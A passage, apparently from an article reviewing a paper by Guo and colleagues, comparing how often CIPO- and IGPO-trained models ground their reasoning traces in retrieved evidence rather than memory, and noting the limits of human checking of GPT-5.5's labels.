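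The human check on CIPO is narrower. People verified the passages that a model had selected as supporting the answer, but Guo and colleagues report no human check of GPT-5.5's labels for whether a trace relied on memory or on evidence. Those labels are at least a different kind of measurement from the masking score. GPT-5.5 classified 41.9% of CIPO's traces as relying on evidence, compared with 29.9% for IGPO, which rewards steps that make the correct answer more probable. Among traces with correct answers, the shares were 70.2% for CIPO and 59.4% for IGPO, so CIPO's advantage isn't only due to its getting more answers right.
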